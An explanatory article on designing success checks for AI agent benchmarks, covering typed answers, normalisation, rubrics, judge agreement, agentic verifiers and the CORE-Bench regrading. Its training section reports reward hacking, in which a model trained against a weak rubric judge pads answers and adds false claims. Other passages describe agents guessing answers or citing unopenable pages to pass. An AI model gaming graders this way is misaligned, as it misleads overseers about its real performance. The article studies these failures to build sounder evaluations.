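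*WebArena Verified*, a repaired version of WebArena from the software company ServiceNow, replaces free text with typed answers. The agent returns a JSON object with the kind of action it took, a status such as "SUCCESS", and a list of results. *WebArena Verified* reports that false fails for one baseline agent fell by about 11% after a review of all 812 tasks.

Some tasks only ask the agent to open a certain page. Under the old check, an agent that ran out of steps while it happened to be on that page would have passed. Now the agent must also return a status reporting success. Relying on the agent's own report is harmless here because the report can only turn a pass into a fail.

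ServiceNow's *v1.0.0*, a guide to the new format, explains typed results with a task that asks for the full address of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls. Agents interpreted "full address" differently, and one returned a long sentence with a street, a town and a county. The new prompt asks for a name, a state and a zip code in separate fields. This makes the comparison easy and also exposes a mistake unrelated to format, since the sentence named one airport and the typed example lists two.

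Typed answers work only if the task has a definite answer, so ServiceNow rewrote some tasks to give them one. In *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation*, the question "What are the main criticisms of this product?" becomes a request for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can reliably grade the new task without a judge model, but the task no longer tests whether the agent can decide which criticisms matter.

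Some false fails remain. For tasks that change a website, WebArena Verified checks that the browser sent a particular request. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes an agent that can publish a forum post through the site's programming interface instead. The predicate then fails the task even though the post exists, because the browser never sent the request.

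### What each normalisation lets through

Every normalisation prevents some false fails and risks some false passes. The examples below mostly use the Northgate invoice.

| Rule | Correct output it rescues | Wrong output it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore case | `NORTHGATE SUPPLIES LTD` | Product code `a10` when `A10` is a different product |
| Remove punctuation | `Northgate Supplies Ltd.` | `135000` for 1350.00 |
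| Remove any currency symbol | `£1,350.00` | `$1,350.00` |
| Accept either order of day and month | `03/04/2026`, meaning 4 March in American order | `03/04/2026`, copied from the payment date |
| Allow a difference of 0.1% | An amount rounded to the nearest pound | `£1,351.00` |
| Look for the expected text anywhere | "You bought 10 chairs" | "You bought 100 chairs" |

The dates are the hardest case because the correct and incorrect outputs are the same string, so no comparison rule can distinguish them. The author's only option is to prevent the ambiguity by asking for dates in one format.

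Ferguson and colleagues suggest a 0.1% tolerance for amounts, which is reasonable for a company's annual revenue but too generous for a bill. When a correct value varies between runs, an author can base the tolerance on repeated runs of the reference solution.

Benchmarks differ in how strictly they match answers. *TimeWarp* ignores case, accents, quotation mark style, and punctuation at the start or end of an answer, but it matches whole words, so "10" no longer matches "100". Zhang and colleagues convert dates and collapse spaces but otherwise require almost all values to be identical, including case. They reject the text "1,000" when the expected value is the number 1000. Strict matching makes more sense when the agent has a schema that describes each field, and lenient matching when it answers in its own words.

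All of this makes it easy to loosen a value comparison too far. An author who writes the rules before any agent has run must imagine both good answers that would fail and bad answers that would pass. After reading the outputs, the author can see which good answers failed, and each one suggests a small, sensible exception. The bad answers that the exception would let through are harder to see, because they may not occur in the sample, or may have passed already, so nobody rereads them.

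Suppose agent A writes "Northgate Supplies Limited" and agent B writes "Northgate Supplies". An author could defend accepting both names, neither, or only the first, and the choice affects which agent scores higher. The table has six rules, and an author can switch each one on or off, so there are 64 possible predicates even before the author chooses the tolerance. A reader of the published predicate can't tell how many the author tried.

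The audit by Gan and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They reviewed only failed runs, so their corrections could only raise the scores. But they recorded the rule and the evidence for each correction and published both sets of scores. Reviewing some passing runs too would have shown how many wrong answers WebArena had accepted from the same agents.

The LlamaIndex benchmark fixes its exceptions before scoring and applies them to every system. For example, an exception might allow either "false" or null for an empty checkbox. For scanned forms, Zhang and colleagues wrote the schema from the blank form, tested it on real scans and froze it before anyone labelled a document. Any later change requires a new version of the schema and another review of the affected fields.

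For other real documents, the researchers ran several extraction systems on a draft schema and read the disagreements. If two readings of a field were both defensible, they rewrote its description and ran the systems again, but if only one was, they counted the other as a system error. Reading the outputs was useful because it exposed ambiguities in the task. They then clarified the instructions for every system instead of loosening the comparison for those that had failed.

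However, if all the systems agreed on a value, it went into the draft answer key. A mistake they all made could therefore become the expected answer, and a system that read the document correctly would then fail.

### DeepWeb-Bench: a rule for each cell

An invoice contains most of its answers, but a financial analyst often has to assemble a number from several documents or conclude that nobody has published it. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPWEB-BENCH*, give agents 100 tasks of this kind. In each one the agent fills in a table of eight companies or similar entities and eight questions, which makes 6,400 cells in all. Every cell gets one of four scores:

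- **1** for a value and a derivation within the tolerance
- **0.5** for a partly correct answer, such as the right range without a derivation
- **0.25** for an attempt of marginal relevance
- **0** for anything else

If no authoritative source gives the number, the agent scores 1 for answering "not available" and justifying it, 0.5 for a wide range with an estimation method, and 0 for any precise value. An unanswered cell also scores 0, so an agent that does nothing gets no credit for the unavailable numbers, unlike the empty JSON object in the LlamaIndex benchmark.

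Xie and colleagues score each of the table's 64 answers separately, rather than asking a judge model for one score for the whole table, because a reader can check a cell against its sources and see which step went wrong. For one cell, the agent has to calculate the gross profit per vehicle of the carmaker BYD. The inputs are the car division's revenue (602 billion yuan), its profit margin (20.2%) and the number of vehicles delivered (4.27 million), which give about 28,500 yuan. GPT-5.5 found all three numbers but applied the margin to the whole company's revenue of 777 billion yuan, and scored 0.5 for the cell.

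The same openness lets readers check the benchmark itself. The paper describes GPT-5.5's answer as 34% below the reference, but the numbers it gives work out to an answer 29% above it, so either the description or one of the inputs must be wrong.

Partial credit makes the overall score harder to interpret. The best system, Codex with GPT-5.5, averages 33.4%, which could mean it got a third of the cells entirely right or two thirds of them half right. To turn the scores into a success predicate, an author would have to choose a threshold, such as counting only cells that score 1.

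GPT-5.5 applies the rules to grade every cell. On a sample of 200 cells, its agreement with human graders was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The winning system also runs on GPT-5.5, and it leads Claude Opus 4.7 by only 1.5 points. Even a slight bias toward answers in the grader's own style could account for that lead, and an agreement figure pooled over all the systems wouldn't reveal the bias.

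## SWE Atlas and agentic verifiers: grading open-ended work with rubrics

There are many good ways to write a research report or explain how a program works, so a grader can't compare the work to one expected value, as it can with a table cell. Evaluation authors instead write a rubric and have a judge model check each criterion. The verdict then depends on how they word the criteria, what evidence they give the judge and how they combine its answers.

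### Replacing "well sourced" with three questions

Suppose a town council asks an agent for a short report on what electric and diesel buses cost. The council wants a link for every price and at least one source that doesn't sell buses. A first draft of the rubric might include the criterion "The report is well sourced". One judge could take this to mean that the report has many links, and another that the links lead to reputable organisations.

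To make this checkable, the author splits it into smaller criteria. Each should be atomic, covering only one thing, and self-contained, so that the judge can answer from the criterion and the evidence alone. "Gives the right price for a diesel bus" is not self-contained, because the judge would have to know the price. Each criterion should also have a yes-or-no answer. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), a study of short-answer marking, found that a judge model agreed well with experts on two-way verdicts but less well on finer scales.

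Suppose the agent reports that an electric bus costs about £400,000, with a link to a manufacturer's price list, and that a diesel bus costs about £250,000, with a link to a transport ministry study. The grading software saves both pages. The price list gives £400,000, but the ministry's figure for a diesel bus is £205,000.

| Criterion | Evidence the judge needs | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every price in the report has a link | The report | yes |
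| Every linked page gives the price that the report takes from it | The report and the saved pages | no |
| At least one linked page comes from an organisation that doesn't sell buses | The saved pages | yes |

The report fails the second criterion. A judge that saw only the report could not have noticed the mistake.

The author also has to decide which criteria are mandatory. These three are, because the council asked for links and an independent source, and a link is useless if the page doesn't support the price. "Puts the prices in a table" could be optional, in which case the software records the answer but leaves it out of the verdict. The complete predicate might look like this:

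```
JUDGE  = one exact model version
PROMPT = one exact text that allows the answers YES, NO and CANNOT TELL

function grade(run, task):
    evidence = task.request, run.report, saved copies of the linked pages
    answers = empty list
    for each mandatory criterion in task.rubric:
        add JUDGE(PROMPT, criterion, evidence) to answers
    if any answer is NO:
        return FAIL
    if any answer is CANNOT TELL:
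        return UNSCORED
    return PASS
```

"Cannot tell" is the right answer if, for example, the software saved a blank page by mistake. But if a page is missing because the agent invented the link, the answer should be "no". Otherwise, an agent could avoid failing by citing pages that nobody can open. The author should write this distinction into the criterion and publish the number of unscored runs.

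### How SWE Atlas writes and applies its rubrics

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to grade parts of programming that tests miss. It comes from Scale AI, which also made SWE-Bench Pro, and contains 284 tasks of three kinds. The third kind is refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Average criteria per task | What a pass requires |
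|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a question about a codebase | 124 | 10.5 | Every criterion |
| Writing tests | 90 | 17.1 | Every mandatory criterion, an accurate list of the new tests, and tests that pass on working code but fail on deliberately broken code |
| Refactoring | 70 | 17.4 | Every mandatory criterion, and no failures in the relevant tests |

Refactoring tasks require agents to remove the old code, but updating the documentation is optional. If only the tests counted, every model in the main comparison would pass 60% to 80% of the refactoring tasks. Under the full predicate, the best agent passes 48.6%.

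Professional software engineers wrote each task and its rubric, and supplied a reference solution that passes every check. A separate team reviewed each task, and then three experts audited it independently. Raghavendra and colleagues removed a criterion if at least two of the three experts called it invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. This is more lenient than OpenAI's review for SWE-bench Verified, in which one severe rating was enough to remove a task.

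At least one questionable criterion survived. A user of Grafana, a monitoring tool, asks how its alert system behaves under heavy load: what it works on next, whether cancelled jobs leave anything behind, and whether results ever appear out of order. One of the 11 mandatory criteria requires the answer to report how the system retries failed evaluations. The user never mentions retries, though they do ask for any messages that stand out, and an attentive agent might well notice retries in the logs. An answer that covers only the other ten points still fails the task, much as correct SWE-bench patches failed tests for features that the issue never described.

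Several of the Grafana criteria also require only that the answer "reports" something, such as whether results appeared out of order. A false report would satisfy these criteria if the judge read them literally. Grading would be stricter if each criterion stated the correct finding or if the judge had the agent's logs.

For a refactoring task, the judge receives the request, the changed lines and one criterion at a time. Its prompt limits it to deciding whether the patch does what the criterion describes, regardless of whether that is a good idea. The patch must satisfy every part of a criterion, but only one of any examples listed after "such as". The judge may answer only YES or NO.

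Some criteria describe faults, such as "Modifies existing test files in the repository". The judge answers YES if the fault is present, and other code turns the YES into a failure. This works when the criterion names the fault directly. But one example in the prompt reads "Does NOT introduce a new dependency on `unsafe` Rust code", even though the judge should answer YES if the patch does introduce one. "Adds `unsafe` Rust code" would avoid the double negative.

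Another criterion is that the patch must not cause a compilation error. The judge can only infer this from the changed lines, whereas a compiler would give a definite answer, so it would be better to check such criteria with code.

### Cohen's kappa

To find out whether a judge applies the criteria correctly, researchers compare its answers with a person's. The simplest measure is the share of criteria on which they agree, but this can be high even for a useless judge. Suppose a person and a judge each assess 100 criteria:

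| | Person: met | Person: not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: met** | 85 | 5 |
| **Judge: not met** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90. But each of them answers "met" 90% of the time, so they would often agree by luck. If both answered at random at these rates, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the judge achieves. With observed agreement a and chance agreement c:

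κ = (a − c)/(1 − c) = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A judge that answered "met" every time would also agree with this person on 90 criteria, but its kappa would be 0. If the person and the judge each marked half of the criteria as met, the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested judges in three ways, on separate samples. In the first test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 graded the same responses, for a total of 1,306 criterion-level judgements. Kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. This test did not include Claude Opus 4.5, the judge used for the published scores.

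In the second test, which measured consistency, Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 criteria. Random variation is therefore a minor problem for this judge, but a consistent judge can still be wrong. A judge given only the bus report would accept the £250,000 price every time, because the evidence of the error is on a page it never receives. Other judges with the same limited evidence would probably agree.

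Only the third test compared the judges with people. On 200 gradings, kappa was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5, which the researchers then chose as their judge. With so few gradings, the difference between the top two could easily be due to chance. The responses also came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so both models were partly grading their own work. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to state the exact judge version and to compare only scores from the same judge.

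Judges can agree closely with each other but less closely with experts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a medical and science study, used a panel of three leading models as judges. Each agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. Against expert labels on a different sample, the three scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The two measures aren't directly comparable, and experts disagree with each other about as much as the models disagree with them. But a developer who had only the first figure would probably trust the panel too much.

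### Letting the judge open the files

A judge that receives an agent's spreadsheet as text may see a total of 500 without knowing whether it is a formula or a typed number. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares four verifiers to test how much such details matter. It uses 24 tasks of the kind junior investment bankers do, such as building a valuation model and a slide deck, with one agent run per task. The rubrics contain 2,464 criteria, about 100 per task.

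Two bankers independently decided whether each run met each criterion, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. The bankers agreed 92.1% of the time. Since about two thirds of the criteria were met, chance agreement would be about 55%, which gives a kappa of 0.82.

The researchers also tested the verifiers on 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar and sending messages, with 396 criteria. All four verifiers in the table use Gemini 3 Flash. An error is a verdict that differs from the human label. The cost is for grading all 24 banking runs once.

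| Verifier | How it gets evidence | Errors, banking | Errors, assistant | Cost, banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | Reads the full transcript but can't open the files | 11.1% | 7.6% | $80.92 |
| Archipelago | Reads text extracted from the changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% | $46.73 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Follows a fixed procedure for finding and reading files | 18.5% | 19.8% | $53.25 |
| Gandalf | Acts as an agent in a copy of the final environment, choosing what to open and run | 9.2% | 5.3% | $9.81 |

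Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf themselves. Its lead over Archipelago on the banking tasks is too small to rule out chance, but Gandalf costs about a fifth as much. Archipelago does much worse on the assistant tasks, where it rejected about half of the criteria that the agent had met. A message or calendar entry may leave little trace in a file, but AutoRubric reads the transcript, which contains the tool call that created the message or entry.

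Grading costs vary mainly with how often the judge rereads the same material. AutoRubric resends the entire transcript for every criterion. Grading a single banking task this way with GPT-5.4 cost $189, and the researchers stopped the test. Gandalf opens the files and then grades about 50 criteria in one session. Even so, grading isn't cheap compared with the work itself, since producing all 24 banking runs cost $14.36.

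A verifier that can run programs could also change the evidence. Gandalf therefore starts only after the agent has finished, works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, and has no tools that can alter the original.

It isn't clear which part of this design helps. Giving Gandalf the agent's own data tools and a page of banking conventions made no measurable difference to its accuracy. One likely reason is that the agent had already saved the data it looked up, and many criteria state the expected number. RewardKit, a verifier in the Harbor framework that also lets an agent inspect the files, did about as well as Gandalf with three of four models and cost less with all four. This suggests that letting an agent inspect the files matters more than the other details of the design, although the researchers compared whole systems and didn't test this feature separately.

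Even with access to files, Gandalf was wrong on 16% of the criteria about visual presentation and 15% of those that required tracing a value from one file or sheet to another, compared with 5% of those about simple data points.

The choice of judge model mostly changed the kind of error. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts for Gandalf on the banking tasks, where the agents actually met 66.3% of the criteria.

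| Judge model | Unmet criteria it accepts | Met criteria it rejects | Criteria it calls met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.8% | 6.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.5% | 9.5% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 2.7% | 16.3% | 56% |

The same work would score ten points lower with the third judge than with the first. The first judge's total is almost exactly right only because its two kinds of error happen to cancel out.

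False fails also add up when every criterion is mandatory. If the first judge's errors were independent, it would fail about half of all perfect answers on a ten-criterion rubric. An author with a long rubric therefore needs a short list of mandatory criteria or a threshold. The banking benchmark gives each criterion a weight.

### Criteria the user never asked for

Experts wrote the banking rubrics, but developers with thousands of tasks often have a language model write theirs. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe what went wrong when they did this for web-browsing agents.

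The researchers' early rubrics contained "phantom criteria", requirements that the user never stated. One user wanted to find a live music event on Eventbrite and songs by the artists on Spotify. The model writing the rubric added criteria for ticket information and links to both sites, so an agent that had done everything the user asked lost points. The researchers changed the instructions so that every criterion had to follow from the request.

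Other rubrics punished one mistake several times. An agent had to find who had the longest surname of all the members of two boy bands, then report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. If the second criterion is "Reports Kirkpatrick's net worth", the agent loses points twice for one error. The revised rubric gives credit for correctly looking up the net worth of the person the agent chose. This revision affects a score that adds up points, but in a pass/fail predicate with only mandatory criteria, the agent still fails, as it should.

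Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a shopper might want organic blueberries, but accept ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. The rubric then needs a criterion for each case, and the verifier drops the one that doesn't apply.

When a single model call both wrote and applied the rubric, the model tended to invent criteria that fitted what the agent had done. Rosset and colleagues therefore had one call write the rubric from the request alone, and gave the run only to later calls. An author can do the same by writing the criteria before opening any transcripts.

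The finished system, the Universal Verifier, produces a process score, which measures how well the agent worked, and an outcome verdict, which records whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that finds the right product but can't buy it because the site requires a login can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. A success predicate should use the outcome verdict. The verifier also searches separately for unrequested side effects, such as a product left in the shopping basket, because a rubric can't list them all in advance.

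The researchers tested outcome verdicts on 140 runs that they had labelled and used during development, and on 106 runs labelled by outside annotators:

| Verifier and model | False passes, development runs | False fails, development runs | False passes, outside runs | False fails, outside runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
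| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier's 8% false-pass rate is a better guide than the 1% the paper emphasises, because the 1% comes from the development runs, which the researchers used to tune the system. The verifier also rejects almost a third of real successes. At the error rates measured on outside data, an agent that actually succeeds half the time would score about 38% with the Universal Verifier and 74% with WebVoyager's judge. Switching WebVoyager's judge to the newer GPT-5.2 reduced its false passes on the development runs to 10% but raised its false fails to 44%.

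The outside annotators judged each run twice, before and after seeing the verifier's reasoning. They changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure, and their kappa with the verifier rose from 0.39 to 0.63. Some of these changes were clearly right. For example, one annotator had initially passed an agent that found a list of neighbourhood maps but never gave it to the user. But people can also defer to a confident explanation, so the first set of labels is the better test of the verifier.

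### One prompt or many

If atomic criteria are better, it might seem that a grader should split every rubric into as many pieces as possible. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, tested this idea and several others. They compared five ways of having a model give a numerical grade:

- **Single rubric:** one call with the experts' full rubric
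- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric in more detail
- **List of items:** a separate yes/no call for each item, with the results added up
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and software sets their weights
- **Prompt optimisation:** a program called DSPy adjusts the prompt to reduce errors on artificial examples

The table gives the average distance between GPT-4.1's grade and the expert grade, as a percentage of the scale. Dev and colleagues applied either the list of items or criteria decomposition to each benchmark, but not both.

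| Method | School essays | Replies to harmful requests | Biology answers | Agents ordering DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 13.4% | 9.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Metaprompting | 13.1% | 43.6% | 12.9% | 13.3% |
| List of items | – | – | 14.4% | 8.6% |
| Criteria decomposition | 13.6% | 23.5% | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 20.2% | 46.9% | 12.2% | 18.8% |

The simplest method is best or nearly best everywhere. RAND's main result is that a single rubric reduces errors by 9 to 25 percentage points, but this is relative to weaker grading models, not the other four methods. On essays and biology answers, most of the methods differ by no more than the margin of error. The study also used older models and excluded those that reason before answering.

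This doesn't contradict the case for atomic criteria. In RAND's decomposition, a model split up a rubric that experts had used to give one overall grade, and software then tuned the weights on artificial examples. Errors in either step could make the result worse. In SWE Atlas, the experts' criteria define success, so there is no overall grade to reproduce.

The study gives better evidence on whether each criterion needs its own call. Separate calls appeared to help some weaker models but not GPT-4.1. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on the biology answers fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. Dücker and colleagues found that Gandalf was slightly more accurate with 16 criteria per session than with 4, at about a third of the cost. When Mahmoud and colleagues graded medical criteria one at a time instead of all together, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points. An author can therefore write atomic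 criteria and still have a strong judge grade several in one call.

### Training a model on the rubric

The errors in a rubric become more serious when a model trains on it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions in this way. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met:

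R = (sum of the weights of the met criteria)/(sum of all the weights)

They then had their panel of three stronger models grade the answers with the same rubrics. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. Early in the medical training, all three panel members rejected 39% of the criteria the judge had just begun to credit, and by the end they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

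The judges' most common mistake, in about a third of the wrongly credited cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. Splitting such criteria would prevent this mistake. In other cases, the judges credited claims that the answer only implied, or a mention of the right general topic.

The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. After using it for medical training, the researchers compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. Three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics. When the same judges assessed quality without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

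The rubrics help explain this. About 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on errors and other things it should avoid. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long as the original's and made more factual claims, including more false ones. The bus rubric has the same weakness. An agent could add pages of correctly linked prices for trams and taxis and still meet all three criteria, even though the extra pages would make the council's report worse.

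The size of the effect is less certain. No humans compared the two sets of answers, and the researchers told the models that judged without a rubric to look for padding and count false claims. They also trained only one model in each set-up. The model trained with the stronger judge did improve on HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors. But those rubrics also put most of their weight on what an answer should contain, so the test might reward the same habits.

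So a rubric can be a reasonable test of a model that never trained on it but a poor target for training. Agents can also adapt to a rubric without reinforcement learning if developers keep adjusting the agents to raise a benchmark score. Raghavendra and colleagues warn that future models may overfit to the wording of SWE Atlas's rubrics and recommend using the benchmark to measure progress without trying to maximise the score.

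A rubric's author can include criteria for padding, irrelevance and false claims from the start, and regularly compare its verdicts with judgements made without the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues also suggest updating the rubric during training as new faults appear, which would mean changing the criteria in response to the outputs being graded.

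## CORE-Bench: a tolerance rule corrected after reading one agent's answers

In December 2025, researchers at Princeton University read one agent's failed answers on their own benchmark and raised the agent's score from 78% to 95%. The predicate had real faults, including a tolerance rule that often allowed no deviation. But the researchers didn't change any other agent's score, and they don't report checking the answers that had passed.

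### Reproducing a paper's results

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) contains 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science, along with their code and data. The agent has to run a paper's code and answer questions about the output, such as the accuracy of a neural network or the label on the axis of a figure. There are 181 questions, between one and eight per paper. Half of the papers are for developing agents and half are for testing them.

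The benchmark has three levels, which all use the same questions. At the easy level, the agent gets the finished output and only has to find the answers. At the medium level, it gets instructions for rebuilding the software environment. At the hard level, it has to work out what to install and which command to run. The best agent in 2024 solved 60% of the easy tasks and 21% of the hard ones.

An agent passes a task only if it answers every question correctly. To prevent lucky passes, Siegel and colleagues gave each task at least one question that they thought an agent couldn't guess, such as one with an open-ended numerical answer.

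### A tolerance that can shrink to nothing

Some programs use random numbers, so a correct rerun can give a slightly different result. To allow for this, Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted any number inside a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the result of one further run 95% of the time. They cite *Prediction Interval* (Spence and Stanley, 2016), which derives such ranges for judging whether a repeated study agrees with the original.

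*CORE-Bench* doesn't print the formula, but Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, a follow-up from the same team, print code that uses the standard one:

mean ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation of their results, and t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, t is 4.30 and the square root is 1.155, so the interval is the mean ± 4.97s.

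With only three runs, the interval is wide. If the runs give accuracies of 81%, 82% and 83%, the standard deviation s is one percentage point and the predicate accepts anything from 77.0% to 87.0%. An agent that ran the wrong version of the model and got 78% would pass. With ten runs and the same mean and standard deviation, the interval would be less than half as wide, from 79.6% to 84.4%.

The rule can accept every possible answer when results are very unstable. Siegel and colleagues describe a program that gave a probability of 0.42 in one run and 0.78 in the next. The interval from those two runs would extend from about −3.4 to 4.6, which includes every possible probability. They left this program out because they wanted only papers with stable results.

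Stable results cause the opposite problem. If all three runs agree exactly, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single number. If each run prints 96.124991, an agent that reports 96.12 fails. An agent also fails if its computer adds the same numbers in a different order and gets 96.12499100000001, which is called a floating-point difference.

Only 17 of the 181 questions had answers that varied between runs. Some of the other 164 had text answers, and the predicate allowed no tolerance on the numeric ones.

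### Two causes of one jump

The Princeton team first tested Claude Opus 4.5 with its own scaffold, CORE-Agent, and the model scored 42%. A scaffold is the software that gives a model instructions and tools and runs it in a loop. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and told the team about several grading errors.

The team spent three days checking his results and announced them on 3 December in a post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The team had read the agent's answers on eight tasks and regraded all eight as correct. Some answers had failed because of floating-point differences, and others because the question allowed more than one reading. The team also removed a ninth task, whose code downloads data from an address that no longer works.

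| Claude Opus 4.5 on the hard level | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, automatic grading | 42.2% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code, automatic grading | 77.8% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code, after the manual regrade | 95.5% | 42 of 44 |

A summary that reports only the first and last scores makes the predicate look much worse than it was, because about two thirds of the rise came from the new scaffold. The exact split depends on the order of the changes. The run with CORE-Agent may also have contained false fails, but nobody regraded it.

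The totals are also off by one task. Adding eight passes to 35 gives 43 out of 44, or 97.7%, with one failure left, but the post reports two failures, which matches the 95.5%. Perhaps the removed task had originally passed, or one of the eight regraded tasks had. The post doesn't explain the difference.

### One corrected score among 49

The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists 49 entries, and only Opus 4.5 with Claude Code has a manual score. The page also shows that entry's automatic score, so readers can still compare entries scored the same way. Opus 4.5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same scaffold by 16 points on automatic scores, but by 33 points if a reader compares Opus's manual score with Sonnet's automatic one.

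Sonnet 4.5's score after the same treatment is unknown. If it had failed all nine affected tasks for the same reasons, its score would rise from 62% to 82%, and Opus would lead by 14 points. If it had actually gotten those tasks wrong, its score would barely change.

In November 2026, the home page of Princeton University's *HAL*, the project that runs the leaderboard, still showed the 95.5% above two scores that nobody had regraded. Checking the other entries would have taken little work, because eight tasks for each makes about 400 answers in total and the leaderboard offers the run records for download.

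### How one-sided correction biases a comparison

Suppose agents A and B each truly solve 80 of 100 tasks. The predicate rejects 10% of correct runs and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Each agent loses eight of its 80 successes and gains two of its 20 failures, so both score 74. A reviewer who never makes a mistake then rereads some of the runs:

| Runs the reviewer rereads | Score of A | Score of B |
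|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 74 |
| A's failures | 82 | 74 |
| Both agents' failures | 82 | 82 |
| All of A's runs | 80 | 74 |
| All runs of both agents | 80 | 80 |

Rereading only A's failures puts A eight points ahead of an equally good agent. It also puts A above its own true success rate, because the two wrong runs that passed still count as successes.

In the earlier formula, correcting every false fail raises s to 1, so the observed rate becomes p + f·(1 − p). This is higher than the true rate p unless the agent is perfect or the predicate never accepts wrong work. The excess is largest for weak agents. With f = 0.1, an agent that truly succeeds 20% of the time would score 28%. If f is the same for all agents, rereading everyone's failures therefore keeps them in the right order but makes the gaps between them look smaller.

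Starting from failures is a reasonable way to find false fails. OpenAI did the same with SWE-bench Verified, but used the findings to retire the benchmark rather than to raise one model's score.

CORE-Bench also had false passes. Nadgir and colleagues later found that in 20 of the 45 hard tasks, an agent could get an answer without reproducing the paper. One question asks for the label of the blue line in a plot. The plotting software draws lines in a standard order of colours, so an agent can guess the label from the code. Another question asks how many counter-arguments the researchers offered in defence of a study, and an agent can find the number by counting rows in a data file.

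By comparison, only 11 tasks had a wrong answer key, an unclear question or a grading error, faults that can make a correct answer fail. A review of failures alone would have missed the more common problem. If Opus 4.5 used any of these shortcuts in December, its 95% score is too high.

Agents also guessed answers at the easier levels. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes models that answered a question about statistical significance with "<0.05" because scientific papers often report that value.

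### Whether the team could have foreseen the errors

In its defence, the Princeton team says that many grading errors appear only when capable agents attempt the tasks. When the team built the benchmark, the best agents solved about 20% of the hard tasks and often got stuck installing software, so few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. Opus 4.5 often gave such answers because it solved tasks slightly differently from how the team had expected.

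Some of the errors fit this explanation well. In one task, all three manual runs gave the same answer. The team ran the code twice more only after several agents failed without any visible mistake, and found that the answer varied. If a program gives its usual answer four times out of five, three runs will all give that answer about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), so three identical runs are weak evidence that a result is stable. In another task, the answer changed when agents used Python 3.12 and newer libraries instead of the paper's Python 3.6.

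The rounding problem was easier to foresee. It follows from the formula whenever s is zero, and the team could have exposed it without running an agent by giving the predicate a correct answer with fewer decimal places. The easy level uses the same questions, and the best agent in 2024 already solved 60% of its tasks, so there were plenty of answers to read. Some of that agent's failures might have revealed the problem a year earlier.

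### The second test set

The team had also prepared a private test set from other papers, which it planned to use once an agent passed 80%. In the December post, the team said it would now do so. Developers can't tune their agents to a private set, but it doesn't protect against errors in the predicate, since the same tolerance rule would reject the same kinds of correct answer on new papers.

The closest thing to a published result is CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution"), from Nadgir and colleagues. It began as 30 tasks that the team wrote at the same time as the hard level, so it may be the private set or overlap with it. The final version covers engineering, physics, economics and computer science. Twelve agents, all OpenAI models in OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold, scored between 84% and 100%. These results suggest high scores carry over to other fields, but they don't test the 95% score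 for Opus 4.5.

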